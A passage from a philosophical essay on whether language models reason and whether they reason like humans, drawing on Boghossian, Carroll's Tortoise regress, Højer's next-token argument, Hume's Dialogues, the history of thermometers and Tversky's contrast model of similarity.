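Reasoning models clearly reason₁ in mathematics and programming. They often write steps that follow from one another, but these steps may not match the process that produced the answer, so they are only partial evidence that the network reasons₂. Whether the network contains general rules depends on its internal mechanisms. Boghossian excludes all machines from reasoning₄. He is interested in a kind of inference for which the thinker is responsible, and he observes that people hold a machine's designers, builders or users responsible, never the machine. He says that he is stipulating this sense of the word, and he allows that Kornblith's definition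 may well fit what people call inference in animals and machines. Someone who says that a model infers in Kornblith's sense is therefore not contradicting Boghossian.

### Do people meet these standards?

The phrase "reasons like a human" makes sense only if ordinary people count as reasoning. Suppose someone knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and then sees that the streets are wet. Many people would conclude that it rained. That does not strictly follow, because a street-cleaning lorry could have wet the streets on a dry night. Psychologists have at least three explanations for why people draw this conclusion.

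According to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people imagine possibilities that the premises allow and accept whatever is true in all those they imagine. In this case most people first imagine a night when it rained and the streets got wet. They conclude that it rained unless they also imagine the lorry. Johnson-Laird denies that this process needs formal rules of inference.

The same people look more sensible on probabilistic accounts, such as Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater's, because these treat them as judging how likely the conclusion is given what they know. Wet streets do make it more likely that it has rained, and very likely in a town with no street-cleaning lorries.

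Dual-process theories divide thinking into two systems. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's description, in which System 1 works quickly and automatically, while System 2 gives attention to effortful tasks such as checking a complex argument. Many versions add that System 1 works by association and that only System 2 follows rules. On such a version, wet streets bring rain to mind by association, and System 2 does not check the thought.

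Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that this division leaves out rule-based inference that is fast and unconscious. They cite an experiment in which people read a conditional, "If p, then q", for two and a half seconds and then saw "p" flashed for 50 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. This made them readier to respond to "q", the conclusion that modus ponens yields. Flashing "q" did not make them readier to respond to "p", whereas a mere association between the two would probably have worked in both directions. In another study, people judged whether an argument was valid faster and more accurately than whether its conclusion was believable. These results concern very simple arguments and do not show that people handle long ones by rule.

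Reasoning₃ is therefore the sense most likely to exclude ordinary people. If Johnson-Laird is right, people seldom if ever reason₃, because they imagine particular situations, and what they know about a subject affects which ones they imagine. A probabilistic theorist should agree, since on that theory the strength of each conclusion depends on beliefs about the content. On the usual dual-process view, people reason₃ only when they make an effort. Everyone reasons₃ all day only if Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum are right. A critic who says that a model does not reason like a human because it has no formal rules relies on a disputed theory of human reasoning.

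Reasoning₂ excludes fewer people, as long as "probable" stays in the definition. If only valid inferences counted, the person looking at the wet streets would not be reasoning₂. Even with probable inferences included, people stop reasoning₂, and do not reason₁ either, when a problem has too many possibilities for them to track.

Whether people reason₄ depends on how explicit the taking has to be. In what Boghossian calls fully explicit reasoning, someone considers a premise, wonders what else it gives them reason to believe, sees that a conclusion follows and believes it for that reason. He admits this is not the most common kind. Someone who remembers last night's rain and reaches for their boots asks no such question. Boghossian answers that they tacitly take the rain to support the conclusion. He compares them to a person who unlocks a phone while thinking about something else, guided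 by instructions they once had to follow deliberately. He also notes that people can always put "so" before the conclusion, and even small children understand that word.

Some cases are harder to fit to the taking condition. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine a man who endures brutal hazing to join a fraternity and afterwards admires it more than members who weren't hazed do. A purely associative mind would connect the fraternity with misery. They explain his admiration as an unconscious inference: he believes he is not stupid and that only a stupid person would go through this for a mediocre club, so he concludes that the club is excellent. He would probably deny having reasoned this way. Smithies doubts more generally that the taking condition can explain all the knowledge people ordinarily think they gain by inference, and argues that a theory of inference can do without the condition.

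### The Tortoise's regress

Any account of what takes a thinker from premises to a conclusion has to deal with a puzzle that Lewis Carroll set in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, a dialogue from 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing.

Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise says it does not yet accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, once he has written C in his notebook. But then it asks why it should accept Z given A, B and C. It would also need (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns months later, Achilles has written down a thousand and one steps, and the Tortoise expects several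 million more.

The Tortoise accepts every premise that Achilles offers but never draws the conclusion, because it treats each rule as one more premise. Accepting a statement of a rule is different from using the rule. At some point a reasoner has to go from premises to conclusion without first consulting another statement that permits the step.

For reasoning₃, this means a system cannot look up every rule it follows. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum propose that the basic rules are part of how the mind works. On their definition, a system has a logical rule built in if, other things being equal, it forms the corresponding conclusion whenever it forms representations with the structure the rule requires. It does not have to represent the rule or know about it. A machine could meet this definition, just as a calculator can carry digits without containing a sentence about carrying.

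Some philosophers think following a rule takes more than this. *What Is It to Follow a Rule?* examines the intuitive idea that following a rule, rather than merely acting in accordance with it, means intending to conform to it and acting on that intention. If reasoning₃ required such intentions, it would be much more like reasoning₄. The regress would also return, because someone with a general intention seems to need an inference to work out what it requires in a particular case.

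Boghossian sees two regresses for reasoning₄. The first concerns how a thinker comes to take the premises to support the conclusion. If they infer this, they need an earlier taking, and so on. He replies that in basic cases people don't infer it but have a "vivid intellectual impression" that when premises like these are true, the conclusion must be true as well. The second regress, the Tortoise's, concerns how someone who takes the conclusion to follow then draws it. If that takes another inference, the same problem arises again. Boghossian responds with the example of a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. Her intention guides her stroke without any inference between seeing the ball and hitting it.

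The tennis player example stops the regress, but it makes it harder to see why no machine could reason₄. Her intention works much as a built-in rule does. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum claim that built-in rules are enough for implicit taking, and that explicit taking requires only that the thinker also be disposed to endorse the step. Their account assumes that thoughts have parts arranged somewhat like the words of a sentence. Other researchers dispute this, and nobody knows whether a language model's internal states are structured that way. But they describe taking in terms of structure and function, which a machine could have. It is less clear that a machine could have the vivid impression, which sounds like an experience.

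Philosophers disagree about which of the two senses comes first. Broome (2012) sets aside the taking condition and keeps the idea that reasoning consists in following rules. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, rejects that idea because he thinks it leaves out the reasoner's own view of the evidence.

### The argument from statistical patterns

Many people who deny that language models reason say that the models only continue statistical patterns. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a careful version. Step by step, it goes as follows:

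1. To reason is to think about something logically and systematically in order to reach a conclusion.
2. A language model is a function that assigns, for any given context, a probability to each possible next token.
3. Training fits this function to a body of text. Nothing in the training objective makes the function respect logic.
4. When a model's output is logical, it therefore reflects regularities in the training data, not a logical mechanism, and nothing guarantees that the output will stay logical.
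5. A process like that is not logical, systematic thinking.
6. So language models do not reason.

The function in step 2 is a Markov kernel, written κ, where κ(y | x) is the probability that y comes next after context x. "Markov" means that the next token depends only on the current context, which has a maximum length.

Højer proposes two measures of how logical such a function is. The first is how much its output changes when someone rewrites x without changing the logic. If t(x) is the rewritten context, the distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) should be at most some small number ε, where distance means the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of tokens. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.97 as the answer to the puzzle about the boxes, but only 0.90 when the labels are listed in a different order. Then ε is at least 0.07.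 The second measure is how reliably the function follows a rule such as modus ponens. Whenever y follows from x by the rule, κ(y | x) should be at least 1 − δ. If a model is given the two premises about rain and gives "wet" a probability of 0.98 after "so the streets are", then δ is at least 0.02. A perfectly logical function would have ε and δ equal to zero.

These would be good measures of reasoning₂. Yet Højer says that they would show only how stable the function is, so apparently no score would persuade him that a model reasons. He would prefer to call what models do "inference", a term that statisticians already use and that lacks the psychological associations of "reasoning". Boghossian, however, reserves "inference" for something that machines cannot do.

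Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, make a similar argument about abduction, which is reasoning from an effect to a probable cause. A chatbot asked why a car will not start on a cold morning may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then settle on the battery. Floridi and colleagues say that the model is stringing together probable sentences, though to the user it seems to be weighing explanations. The many explanations of car trouble that people have written usually end by naming the most likely cause, so the model's answer does too. Floridi and colleagues take the same view of models with hidden chains of thought, because these models also produce the hidden text token by token.

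### Which premise carries the argument

The usual reply is that a low-level description of a system does not exclude a higher-level one. A calculator consists of transistors switching on and off, and it also multiplies. Cells in a person's brain exchange electrical and chemical signals while she works out where the coin is. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a system that predicts tokens cannot also reason. "Predicts the next token" describes what a network has to produce, not how. After the words "so the coin must be in the", a good way to predict the next word is to work out where the coin is. Rothschild therefore treats next-token prediction as a very basic model of inference in language, and asks how good the inferences are.

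Floridi and colleagues use an example to show how much depends on the level of description. Jones tosses a coin each morning and wears a suit if and only if it lands heads. His clothes look random to people who don't know about the coin, but anyone who has seen the toss can predict them perfectly.

The reply shows only that the low-level description "assigns probabilities to next tokens" leaves open whether a model reasons, and it gives no positive reason to think that one does. Ned Block's imaginary machine with its table of conversations also fits that description, and it does not reason₃.

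Step 2 of Højer's argument therefore does not support its conclusion. A program could take premises, test every combination of truth values, and print a valid conclusion with probability 1. It would assign probabilities to next tokens, so it would also be a Markov kernel, even though it is fully logical.

Step 3 needs updating for reasoning models. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, distinguish base models, trained only to continue text, from models with further training. A base model's training does not favor right answers, because even a good textbook contains wrong ones. The model may continue a multiple-choice question with "C" followed by an explanation of why C is a common mistake. Further training changes this by using examples of successful answers or rewarding correct ones. The model still predicts tokens, but correctness now affects which tokens are probable. Højer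 could fairly reply that developers reward correct answers rather than valid steps, though schools reward children in much the same way.

The missing guarantee in step 4 does not support the argument either, because people aren't guaranteed to be logical, as the man who was misled about roses shows. The argument depends on the other half of step 4, the claim that logical output reflects regularities in the data and not a logical mechanism. But it could reflect both. A network trained to match regularities might develop a general rule, because a rule is a compact way to predict many different sentences, though it also might not. Højer himself says it is not known whether language models can enforce logical structure even in principle, though he thinks recent research points the other way.

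A mechanism that Chan and colleagues discuss illustrates the alternative. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to", some networks find the names, suppress the one that has already appeared twice and output the other, "Mary". Suppose a network used a similar routine on the letters in "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are". It would output C, the only letter that occurs once, and the conclusion would be valid. It would also output C given "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", but that conclusion would be invalid. Such a network matches a pattern and does not reason₃. To find out whether a model works this way, researchers have to look inside it or choose test items as carefully as these two.

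Floridi and colleagues deny that language models reason mainly because, they say, models lack words connected to perception, a concept of truth, and any way of checking an explanation against the world. They also call the core of a language model stochastic, meaning that it works by chance and probability. But they would still deny that a model reasons if an engineer set it always to choose the most probable token, so that it gave the same answer every time. The things they say models lack are requirements for understanding, and they would count against a machine that worked by strict logic as much as against one that worked by statistics.

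### What is left to disagree about

Once people say which sense they mean, several factual questions remain. For reasoning₁, they can ask which problems a model solves, across how many subjects, and with what help from other software. For reasoning₂, they can ask how often a model's steps follow from the earlier ones, and whether they still do when someone rewords the problem.

Whether a model has reasoning₃ depends on what kind of mechanism produces its answers. The blog post *Can Large Language Models Reason?* contrasts abstract reasoning with something less general, such as memorising the training data. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest a way of telling inference from association in people. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that all the yellow ones were part of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An association between the two would fade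 only after the person had many times met bananas without yellow and yellow without bananas. An experimenter could try something similar on a model by stating in the prompt that bananas are red and seeing which of its later conclusions change. The result would be evidence about the mechanism, though the model might also have learned from its training text how people respond to made-up premises.

Reasoning₄ is harder, because people who say models lack understanding may mean several things. Some of these raise factual questions, such as whether a model receives input from cameras or corrects its errors when it has the chance. If taking the premises to support a conclusion is a matter of built-in rules and a disposition to endorse the result, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think, researchers can investigate that too. Rothschild thinks much of the remaining disagreement is verbal. He wants to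 know only whether a system can draw reasonable inferences, "in the mechanical sense of spitting them out", and he says critics who require the right mental states are using "reason" in a different sense.

He is right about many of those critics, but perhaps not all. Suppose Ana and Ben agree about a model's rules, reliability, sensors and ability to correct itself, but Ben still says the model does not see that the conclusion follows. If he means that it lacks the vivid impression Boghossian describes, he is probably talking about consciousness. Ana may think the model has such experiences, or that nothing is missing from a system that does everything Ben has listed. They would then disagree about one of Chalmers's bedrock concepts, so barring the words "reason" and "understand" would not end the dispute.

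Whether a model is conscious and whether reasoning requires consciousness are separate questions. If Ana and Ben agreed that the model has no experiences, they could still disagree about whether to say that it reasons, and that disagreement might be only about the word. Not everyone would accept that it is only about the word. For Boghossian, inference matters because it gives thinkers reasons for which others can call them rational or irrational. Someone could hold that only a conscious being can have reasons in this way, so a model without experiences could print a flawless proof and still not be justified in believing its conclusion or anything else. Ana might answer that anything that gets from true premises to true conclusions as reliably as the model does needs nothing more to be justified. They would then be arguing about what justifies a belief, which philosophers debated about people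 long before language models existed.

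## Hume's argument that disputes about degrees of likeness to a mind cannot be settled

Suppose Ana and Ben choose one sense of "reason" and agree that the model reasons in that sense. They can still argue about the words "like a person". Ana says the model reasons somewhat like a person, and Ben says it reasons very differently. Neither has said how much likeness "somewhat" requires, so it is hard to see what result would prove either wrong.

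The Scottish philosopher David Hume described a similar dispute about God in *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). In it, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so its cause must resemble a human mind. The sceptic Philo attacks this argument for most of the conversation, but in Part 12 he grants that nature resembles the products of human skill, and suggests that believers and atheists disagree largely about words.

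### Philo's argument

Philo relies on a rule that Cleanthes also uses, that similar effects have similar causes. Nature resembles human products in some ways, so its cause probably resembles a human mind to some extent. But nature also differs from them considerably, so its cause must differ from a human mind in proportion. Philo thinks nobody can reasonably deny either point, and he calls the question of whether such a cause deserves the name "mind" "a mere verbal controversy". He then questions both sides, and his argument runs as follows:

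1. The theist grants that the divine mind is immensely different from the human mind. The more pious the theist, the more readily he says so.
2. The atheist grants that all the operations of nature bear some remote analogy to one another, even such different things as a rotting turnip, the way animals reproduce and the way people think. He must then also grant that whatever first put the universe in order probably bears some remote analogy to human thought.
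3. Both therefore accept that the source of order is a little like a human mind and also very unlike it. They differ only about the degree.
4. Degrees of such a quality have no exact measure.
5. A dispute about them is therefore merely verbal, or perhaps "still more incurably ambiguous".

Philo also predicts that if the theist and the atheist keep quarrelling, they may change sides without noticing. The theist will exaggerate how much God differs from frail and changeable creatures, while the atheist will exaggerate how much all the operations of nature resemble one another.

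### Why definitions do not help

Hume has Philo say that only clear definitions can settle ordinary verbal disputes. The people arguing about the squirrel could define "going round" by the points of the compass and then check whether the man had passed them. Philo says definitions cannot settle other disputes, such as whether Hannibal was a great, a very great or a superlatively great man, or how beautiful Cleopatra was.

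Suppose a historian defines a "very great" general as one of exceptional ability. Her colleague must then ask how much ability is exceptional, and any answer is likely to contain another word of degree. If greatness came in units, she could give a number. Without units, two people may admire Hannibal equally while one calls him "great" and the other "superlatively great", or they may both call him "very great" but admire him unequally. The parties to an ordinary verbal dispute can discover that they agree. Philo thinks that these people cannot, which is why he calls their dispute "incurably ambiguous".

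### Whom Hume was answering

Hume added the paragraph about the turnip to his manuscript in 1776, the year he died. Jacovides, in *Hume and the Rotting Turnip*, argues that it was a friendly reply to atheists Hume had met in the 1760s. They included the Earl Marischal, a Scottish nobleman, as well as Baron d'Holbach and Denis Diderot, whom Hume knew from his time at the British embassy in Paris. A visitor to Paris reported that the French thought Hume too religious, though people in Britain thought him not religious enough. In a story Diderot told, Hume says at d'Holbach's table that he has never seen an atheist, and d'Holbach replies that fifteen of the eighteen people present are atheists and the other three do not know what to think.

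According to Jacovides, the turnip is a joke about these men's biology. In the late 1740s, the priest John Needham heated mutton broth in a sealed flask, found microscopic organisms in it some days later, and concluded that living things arise from a force within organic matter. Other naturalists later proved him wrong. Marischal wrote to Hume in 1764 that if fermentation in a small bottle could produce a tiny animal, the elements of the whole globe might produce an oak or an elephant. Diderot and d'Holbach drew similar conclusions. These atheists believed that the order in living things came from something like rotting, so Philo only had to make them admit that rotting slightly resembles thinking.

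Most commentators see the paragraph as an attack on believers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Religion*, the atheist can safely concede a remote analogy between the cause of the world and a mind, because analogies with other parts of nature are just as plausible. The philosopher Graham Priest, whom Jacovides quotes, thinks the concession has no content, since any two things are analogous. Jacovides believes that Hume was instead teasing the atheists. Some pious theologians thought the source of order resembled a mind even less than the atheists did, and the atheists' fondness for analogies should have made them friendlier to the argument from design.

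Jacovides's case is circumstantial, because the paragraph names no opponents, but it explains why Hume chose something that rots. Mori (2018) suspects that whether Hume was a theist or an atheist may be another verbal dispute. He adds that readers keep returning to the question, perhaps because it is worth discussing anyway.

### The argument applied to a language model

Neither Hume nor Jacovides applies the argument to machines that might think, but it is easy to adapt. Philo would first ask Ana whether she admits the model differs greatly from a person. She does, since it has no body and has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. He would then ask Ben, who thinks the model is a larger version of the program that suggests the next word on a phone, whether that program bears some remote resemblance to a person guessing how a friend's sentence will end. Ben reluctantly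 agrees that it does, and that the model must then bear some resemblance to a person too. Ana and Ben now both accept that the model is somewhat like a person and very different from one, so Philo would ask what they are arguing about.

They might also change sides, as Hume predicted. Ana defends the model by saying that it can check thousands of possibilities without getting bored, which no person can do. Ben plays it down by saying that it only repeats habits picked up from people's writing, as most human thinking does too. Ana is now emphasising the difference, and Ben the likeness. But this would not prove that they had nothing to disagree about. Ana may have cared all along about how good the model's reasoning is, and Ben about whether there is anything mysterious in it. They could argue about either question without mentioning likeness to a person.

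Hume gives another example, about emphasis, in a footnote. He writes that sceptics and dogmatists both admit that human knowledge faces insoluble difficulties and that people must go on believing and reasoning all the same. Out of habit, caprice or inclination, sceptics dwell on the difficulties and dogmatists on the need to go on believing and reasoning. Similarly, two journalists could accept the same test results, but one could write mainly about a model's medals in mathematics and the other about its silly mistakes. Their readers might think that the journalists disagreed about what the model can do.

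### What the two sides have conceded

Ben has conceded very little. If any two things resemble each other in some respect, a person resembles a thermostat and a turnip as well as a language model. If Ana means only that the model has some likeness to a person, her claim is as empty as Priest thinks the conclusion about God is. But comparisons of likeness can have content. A violin resembles a viola more than it resembles a spade, though it has some likeness to each. Ana could claim that the model is more like a person than the phone program is in how much its answers depend on the meaning of the question. Ben could deny this without taking back his concession.

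Not everybody concedes that the difference is vast, either. Cleanthes says earlier in the *Dialogues* that a mind without distinct and successive thoughts would be no mind at all, so he cannot accept a God as unlike people as the one most theologians describe. Philo replies that by this standard Cleanthes would be the only theist in the world. But Philo's argument about degrees of likeness works only on people who make both concessions. A researcher who believed that a model and a person solved the box puzzle by the same procedure would not concede that their methods differed greatly.

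Even when both sides make the concessions, they may still differ in more than degree. Keith Yandell objects that Jewish, Christian and Muslim believers think the creator is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect, which no atheist accepts. Jacovides replies on Hume's behalf that once people say God is radically unlike a human mind, it becomes unclear what they mean by saying that God knows something or is good.

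That answer is less convincing when applied to a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Philo objects to the argument from design partly because people have experience of only one universe and none of its cause. Ana and Ben, by contrast, can give the model as many puzzles as they like, and researchers can look inside it, though they understand only part of what they find. If Ben says "very differently" because he believes the model adapted a familiar solution, testing it on a hundred reworded puzzles could give him reason to change his mind.

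Near the end of Part 12, Hume has Philo suggest that we can do little with the remote analogy except assent to it, provided certain conditions hold. One is that it "affords no inference that affects human life". The same condition is a good test for Ana and Ben's dispute. If Ana expects the model to cope with unfamiliar problems because it is somewhat like a person, and Ben expects it to fail because it is so different, their words of degree express different predictions. If they expect exactly the same of it, they may disagree only about the words.

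### Ranking without a measure

Philo seems to assume that without an exact measure, nobody can settle a dispute about degree. In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, however, Hume had written that people cannot exactly judge degrees of colour, taste, heat or cold when the difference is very small, but can easily tell which is greater when the difference is considerable. People can rank Hannibal above a general who lost every battle without having a unit of greatness. Likewise, a model that solves all hundred reworded versions of a puzzle is, in this respect, more like a competent adult than a model that solves only the original.

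Hume says in *Of the Dignity or Meanness of Human Nature* that people fall much further short of perfect wisdom than animals fall short of people. He can compare these two gaps without a unit of measurement because he thinks the first is infinite.

The same essay explains how some disputes about degree arise. When a dog and a horse are the same size, people marvel at how big the dog is and how small the horse is, because they implicitly compare each animal with others of its species. Whenever Hume hears a dispute, he asks whether it depends on a comparison and, if so, whether both sides are comparing the same things. In a similar example from Chalmers, one person says that the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another says that he isn't, meaning not tall for a basketball player.

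Such disputes are verbal, but people can settle them by saying what comparisons they have in mind. Ana may be thinking that the model is much more like a person than a pocket calculator is, while Ben is thinking that it is much less like him than his sister is. Once they say so, they may find that they agree about both comparisons. Philo was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody can ever settle a dispute over "somewhat" and "very".

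People can also disagree when they have the same comparison in mind. Chalmers imagines two people who agree on a man's height and all other relevant facts, but dispute whether he is tall. Chalmers counts this as a verbal dispute even if, as the philosopher Timothy Williamson holds, a sharp boundary that nobody can know separates tall from not tall. One of the two would then be right, but only about where the word "tall" stops applying.

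Knowing the man's height in centimetres lets them see that they agree about the man and disagree only about the word "tall", though it does not settle whether he is tall. Historians have no such number for Hannibal's greatness, but they can list what he did, including his crossing of the Alps, his victory at Cannae and his defeat at Zama. If they agree about everything he did and how difficult it was, but still dispute whether he was "very" or "superlatively" great, they have good evidence that the dispute is verbal. This evidence is weaker than a shared measurement, because difficulty is itself a matter of degree. But it is often good enough, so people can sometimes discover that they agree even about a quality nobody can measure.

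### What thermometers settled

Hume included heat among the qualities that people cannot judge exactly, but scientists learned to measure it. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* explains that early devices called thermoscopes showed only which of two things was warmer, while thermometers also show by how much.

At first, thermometers were hardly more useful for comparing results. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, quotes the astronomer Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that each workman marked the degrees by a standard of his own. One remedy was to use fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. But thermometers containing different liquids could agree at both points and disagree in between, as these readings from the notes show:

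| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers put these five temperatures in the same order but space them differently. The steps from the first row to the second and from the second to the third are equal on the mercury thermometer, but they are 5 and 21 degrees on the water thermometer. Measurement had shifted the dispute from heat to which thermometer to use. To find out which liquid expands evenly as it warms, an experimenter must already be able to measure temperature, and that requires a thermometer.

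The NYU notes list four attitudes to that choice. Some hold that each type of thermometer defines its own standard of temperature. Others would pick any one type as the standard by convention, and others would pick the type that makes the laws of heat simplest. Realists hold that temperature exists whatever people decide, so only one type of thermometer can be right.

Later work made the choice less arbitrary. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury with a thermocouple, which registers temperature through the electric current across a heated junction of two metals. He got −40.5 °C, and according to the NYU notes, six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. The agreement would be surprising if the current and the alcohol were not responding to the same quantity. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*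 explains that theory also gives scientists a reason to trust gas thermometers more than others, because in ideal gas theory a gas's behaviour has a simple linear relation to absolute temperature.

Researchers who study how closely a model resembles a person must also choose how to measure the resemblance. One researcher may count the questions that a model and a person both answer correctly, while another counts the mistakes that both make, and the two counts may rank the same models differently. Independent measures may converge, as Pouillet's did, but they may not, because likeness to a person could be several quantities rather than one.

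Psychologists still debate whether mental attributes have amounts or can only be ranked. *Thermoscopes, thermometers, and the foundations of measurement* points out that this debate is substantive, because the answer affects which statistical methods psychologists may use. For example, averages can mislead when the steps on a scale are unequal, and the same caution applies to scores for likeness to a mind.

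Even a perfect thermometer would not settle every dispute about heat. Water at 30 °C is cool for a bath but warm for a swimming pool, and two people who are both thinking of swimming pools can agree that the water is 28 °C and still disagree about whether it is warm. Similarly, if researchers had an agreed scale of likeness from 0 to 100 and a model scored 70, Ana and Ben could accept that score and still disagree, with Ana calling the model "somewhat like a person" and Ben calling it "very different".

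### Which disputes the argument reaches

Hume's argument applies to Ana and Ben if they are making the same comparison and agree about what the model does, how it does it and what it will do in future. If they then argue over "somewhat like" and "very different", they are arguing about words. A measurement would not end the argument, because they would agree about the number too.

Hume's argument also applies to close comparisons in a respect that nobody can measure. Suppose Ana thinks one of two models explains its answers in a slightly more human way, and Ben thinks the other does. They may be unable to tell whether they judge the explanations differently or only use "human" differently. This fits Philo's description of an incurable ambiguity, although a good measure could one day remove the ambiguity, as thermometers did for small differences in heat.

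Hume's argument does not apply to a dispute about which of two systems is more like a person in a stated respect when the difference is large. It also does not apply when people use "somewhat" and "very" to sum up different beliefs about how a model works or what it will do. When someone says only that AI is "nothing like us" or "a lot like us", a listener has to ask what the speaker is comparing AI with, and in what respect, to tell whether the argument applies.

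## Similarity in one respect and similarity overall

When Ana says that a model is a lot like a person, Ben can ask in what respect. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that until somebody answers this question, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), he called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, give the example of Mary, who says that John is similar to Bill. Her listener may have no idea what she means until she adds that both men are avid chess players.

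Goodman argued that any two things have countless properties in common. Ana and a language model are both younger than the Great Pyramid, and neither has been to Mars. They also differ in countless ways, so counting all their properties cannot determine how similar they are, and someone has to choose which properties count. But after making that choice, the speaker can name the shared properties, and the word "similar" adds nothing. Goodman compared similarity to motion, which also needs a frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the track, so it is pointless to argue about whether she is moving without specifying the frame.

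Morreau (2010), in *It Simply Does Not Add Up*, recalls Goodman's further observation that anyone who compares things in several respects must also decide how much each one matters, and that these weights vary from one occasion to the next.

### How people fill the blank

Medin and his co-authors, all psychologists, take Goodman's criticism seriously but reply that people choose the respects in which they compare things in regular ways. One of their examples comes from Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977), in which people had to choose the country most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Poland and Hungary were both communist at the time, so the first set of choices drew attention to politics, and more people chose Sweden, a democracy like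 Austria. Including Norway drew attention to geography, and most people chose Hungary, Austria's neighbour. Tversky could predict the change because other people had already grouped the same countries in these ways.

The wording of a comparison also affects which respects people consider. When someone says that an atom is like the solar system, listeners look for shared relations, such as one thing revolving around another, and ignore the sun's heat and color. Children learn to do this gradually. A typical five-year-old says that a cloud is like a sponge because both are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back. Someone who says that a model reasons like a human is probably also talking about relations, such as how its conclusions depend on its premises. Someone who replies that the model runs on silicon is comparing physical properties instead, as the five-year-old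 does.

Medin and colleagues also think Goodman overlooked what unspecific claims of similarity are for. A hiker who sees an unfamiliar snake that looks like a rattlesnake in several ways will keep away from it, because things alike in many known ways are often alike in unknown ones. A speaker who says only that two things are similar can leave room for likenesses nobody has found yet. Someone who hears that a model is like a human may similarly expect the same problems to be hard for both, and that is a factual expectation that may be wrong.

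This reply shows that each listener fills the blank systematically, but two listeners may fill it differently. Someone who has just used a pocket calculator may notice how well the model converses, while someone who has just taught a class may notice that it never gets bored. Medin and colleagues also admitted in 1993 that psychologists had no credible account of which respects people attend to when they compare abstract things, such as the United States and Canada. The same problem applies to reasoning, which is at least as abstract as a country.

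### Tversky's contrast model

Psychologists before Tversky usually represented things as points in a space, with similar things close together. Distances in a space are the same in both directions, and the direct route between two points is never longer than a detour. Tversky doubted that similarity has these properties. In an example he based on William James, Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Likewise, a language model resembles the program that suggests words on a phone, because both predict text, and it resembles a person in its answers to puzzles, but the phone program isn't much like a person.

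Tversky compared sets of features instead. His contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

The symbols have these meanings:

- a is the thing that the speaker is describing, and b is the thing that the speaker compares it with.
- A is the set of a's features, and B is the set of b's features.
- A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B contains those that only a has, and B − A contains those that only b has.
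- f gives each set of features a number that represents how much those features stand out.
- θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. They determine how much the shared features raise the score, and how much a's own features and b's own features lower it.

Suppose a researcher lists 14 features of the ways in which a model and a person solve puzzles. They share 6 features, 3 belong only to the model and 5 belong only to the person. Let each feature count equally, so that f is just the number of features in a set, and let θ = 1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The model's likeness to the person is then

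(1 × 6) − (0.9 × 3) − (0.1 × 5) = 6 − 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.8

For the person's likeness to the model, a and b change places:

(1 × 6) − (0.9 × 5) − (0.1 × 3) = 6 − 4.5 − 0.3 = 1.2

Both scores come from the same 14 features. They differ because α is larger than β, so features that belong only to the thing the speaker is describing lower the score most. These are the things only the model does when the question is "How much is the model like a person?", and the things only people do when it is "How much is a person like the model?" If α and β were both 0.5, the two sets of features would count equally, and the score would be 2 in both directions.

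Tversky expected α to be larger than β because people concentrate on the thing they are describing. He gave two groups of 77 students the same 21 pairs of countries in opposite orders and asked them to rate, on a 20-point scale, how similar one country was to the other. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the reverse. When he asked 69 other students which phrasing they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. Later experimenters found such asymmetric ratings only under fairly narrow conditions, so weights as far apart as 0.9 and 0.1 probably exaggerate the effect.

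Even a small asymmetry can lead people to disagree. Ana may start from the model and notice that people also do nearly everything it does, while Ben may start from people and notice how much they do that the model never does. They could both be right about the same list because they are answering different questions.

The scores also depend on how the researcher divides up the features. If she replaces one of the model's three features with three finer ones, the model has five features of its own. The likeness then falls to 1 in both directions, so the asymmetry disappears, though the model hasn't changed. Tversky could reply that f should give the three finer features the same total weight as the one they replaced. That would work, but the researcher would have to know how much weight to give a feature before deciding how to list it. *On the similarity of features* objects more generally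 that people identify features by judging similarity, so nobody can list a thing's features independently of a comparison. Medin and colleagues repeat an example from Benny Shanon, in which several aunts look at their newborn nephew and each sees the features of a different ancestor.

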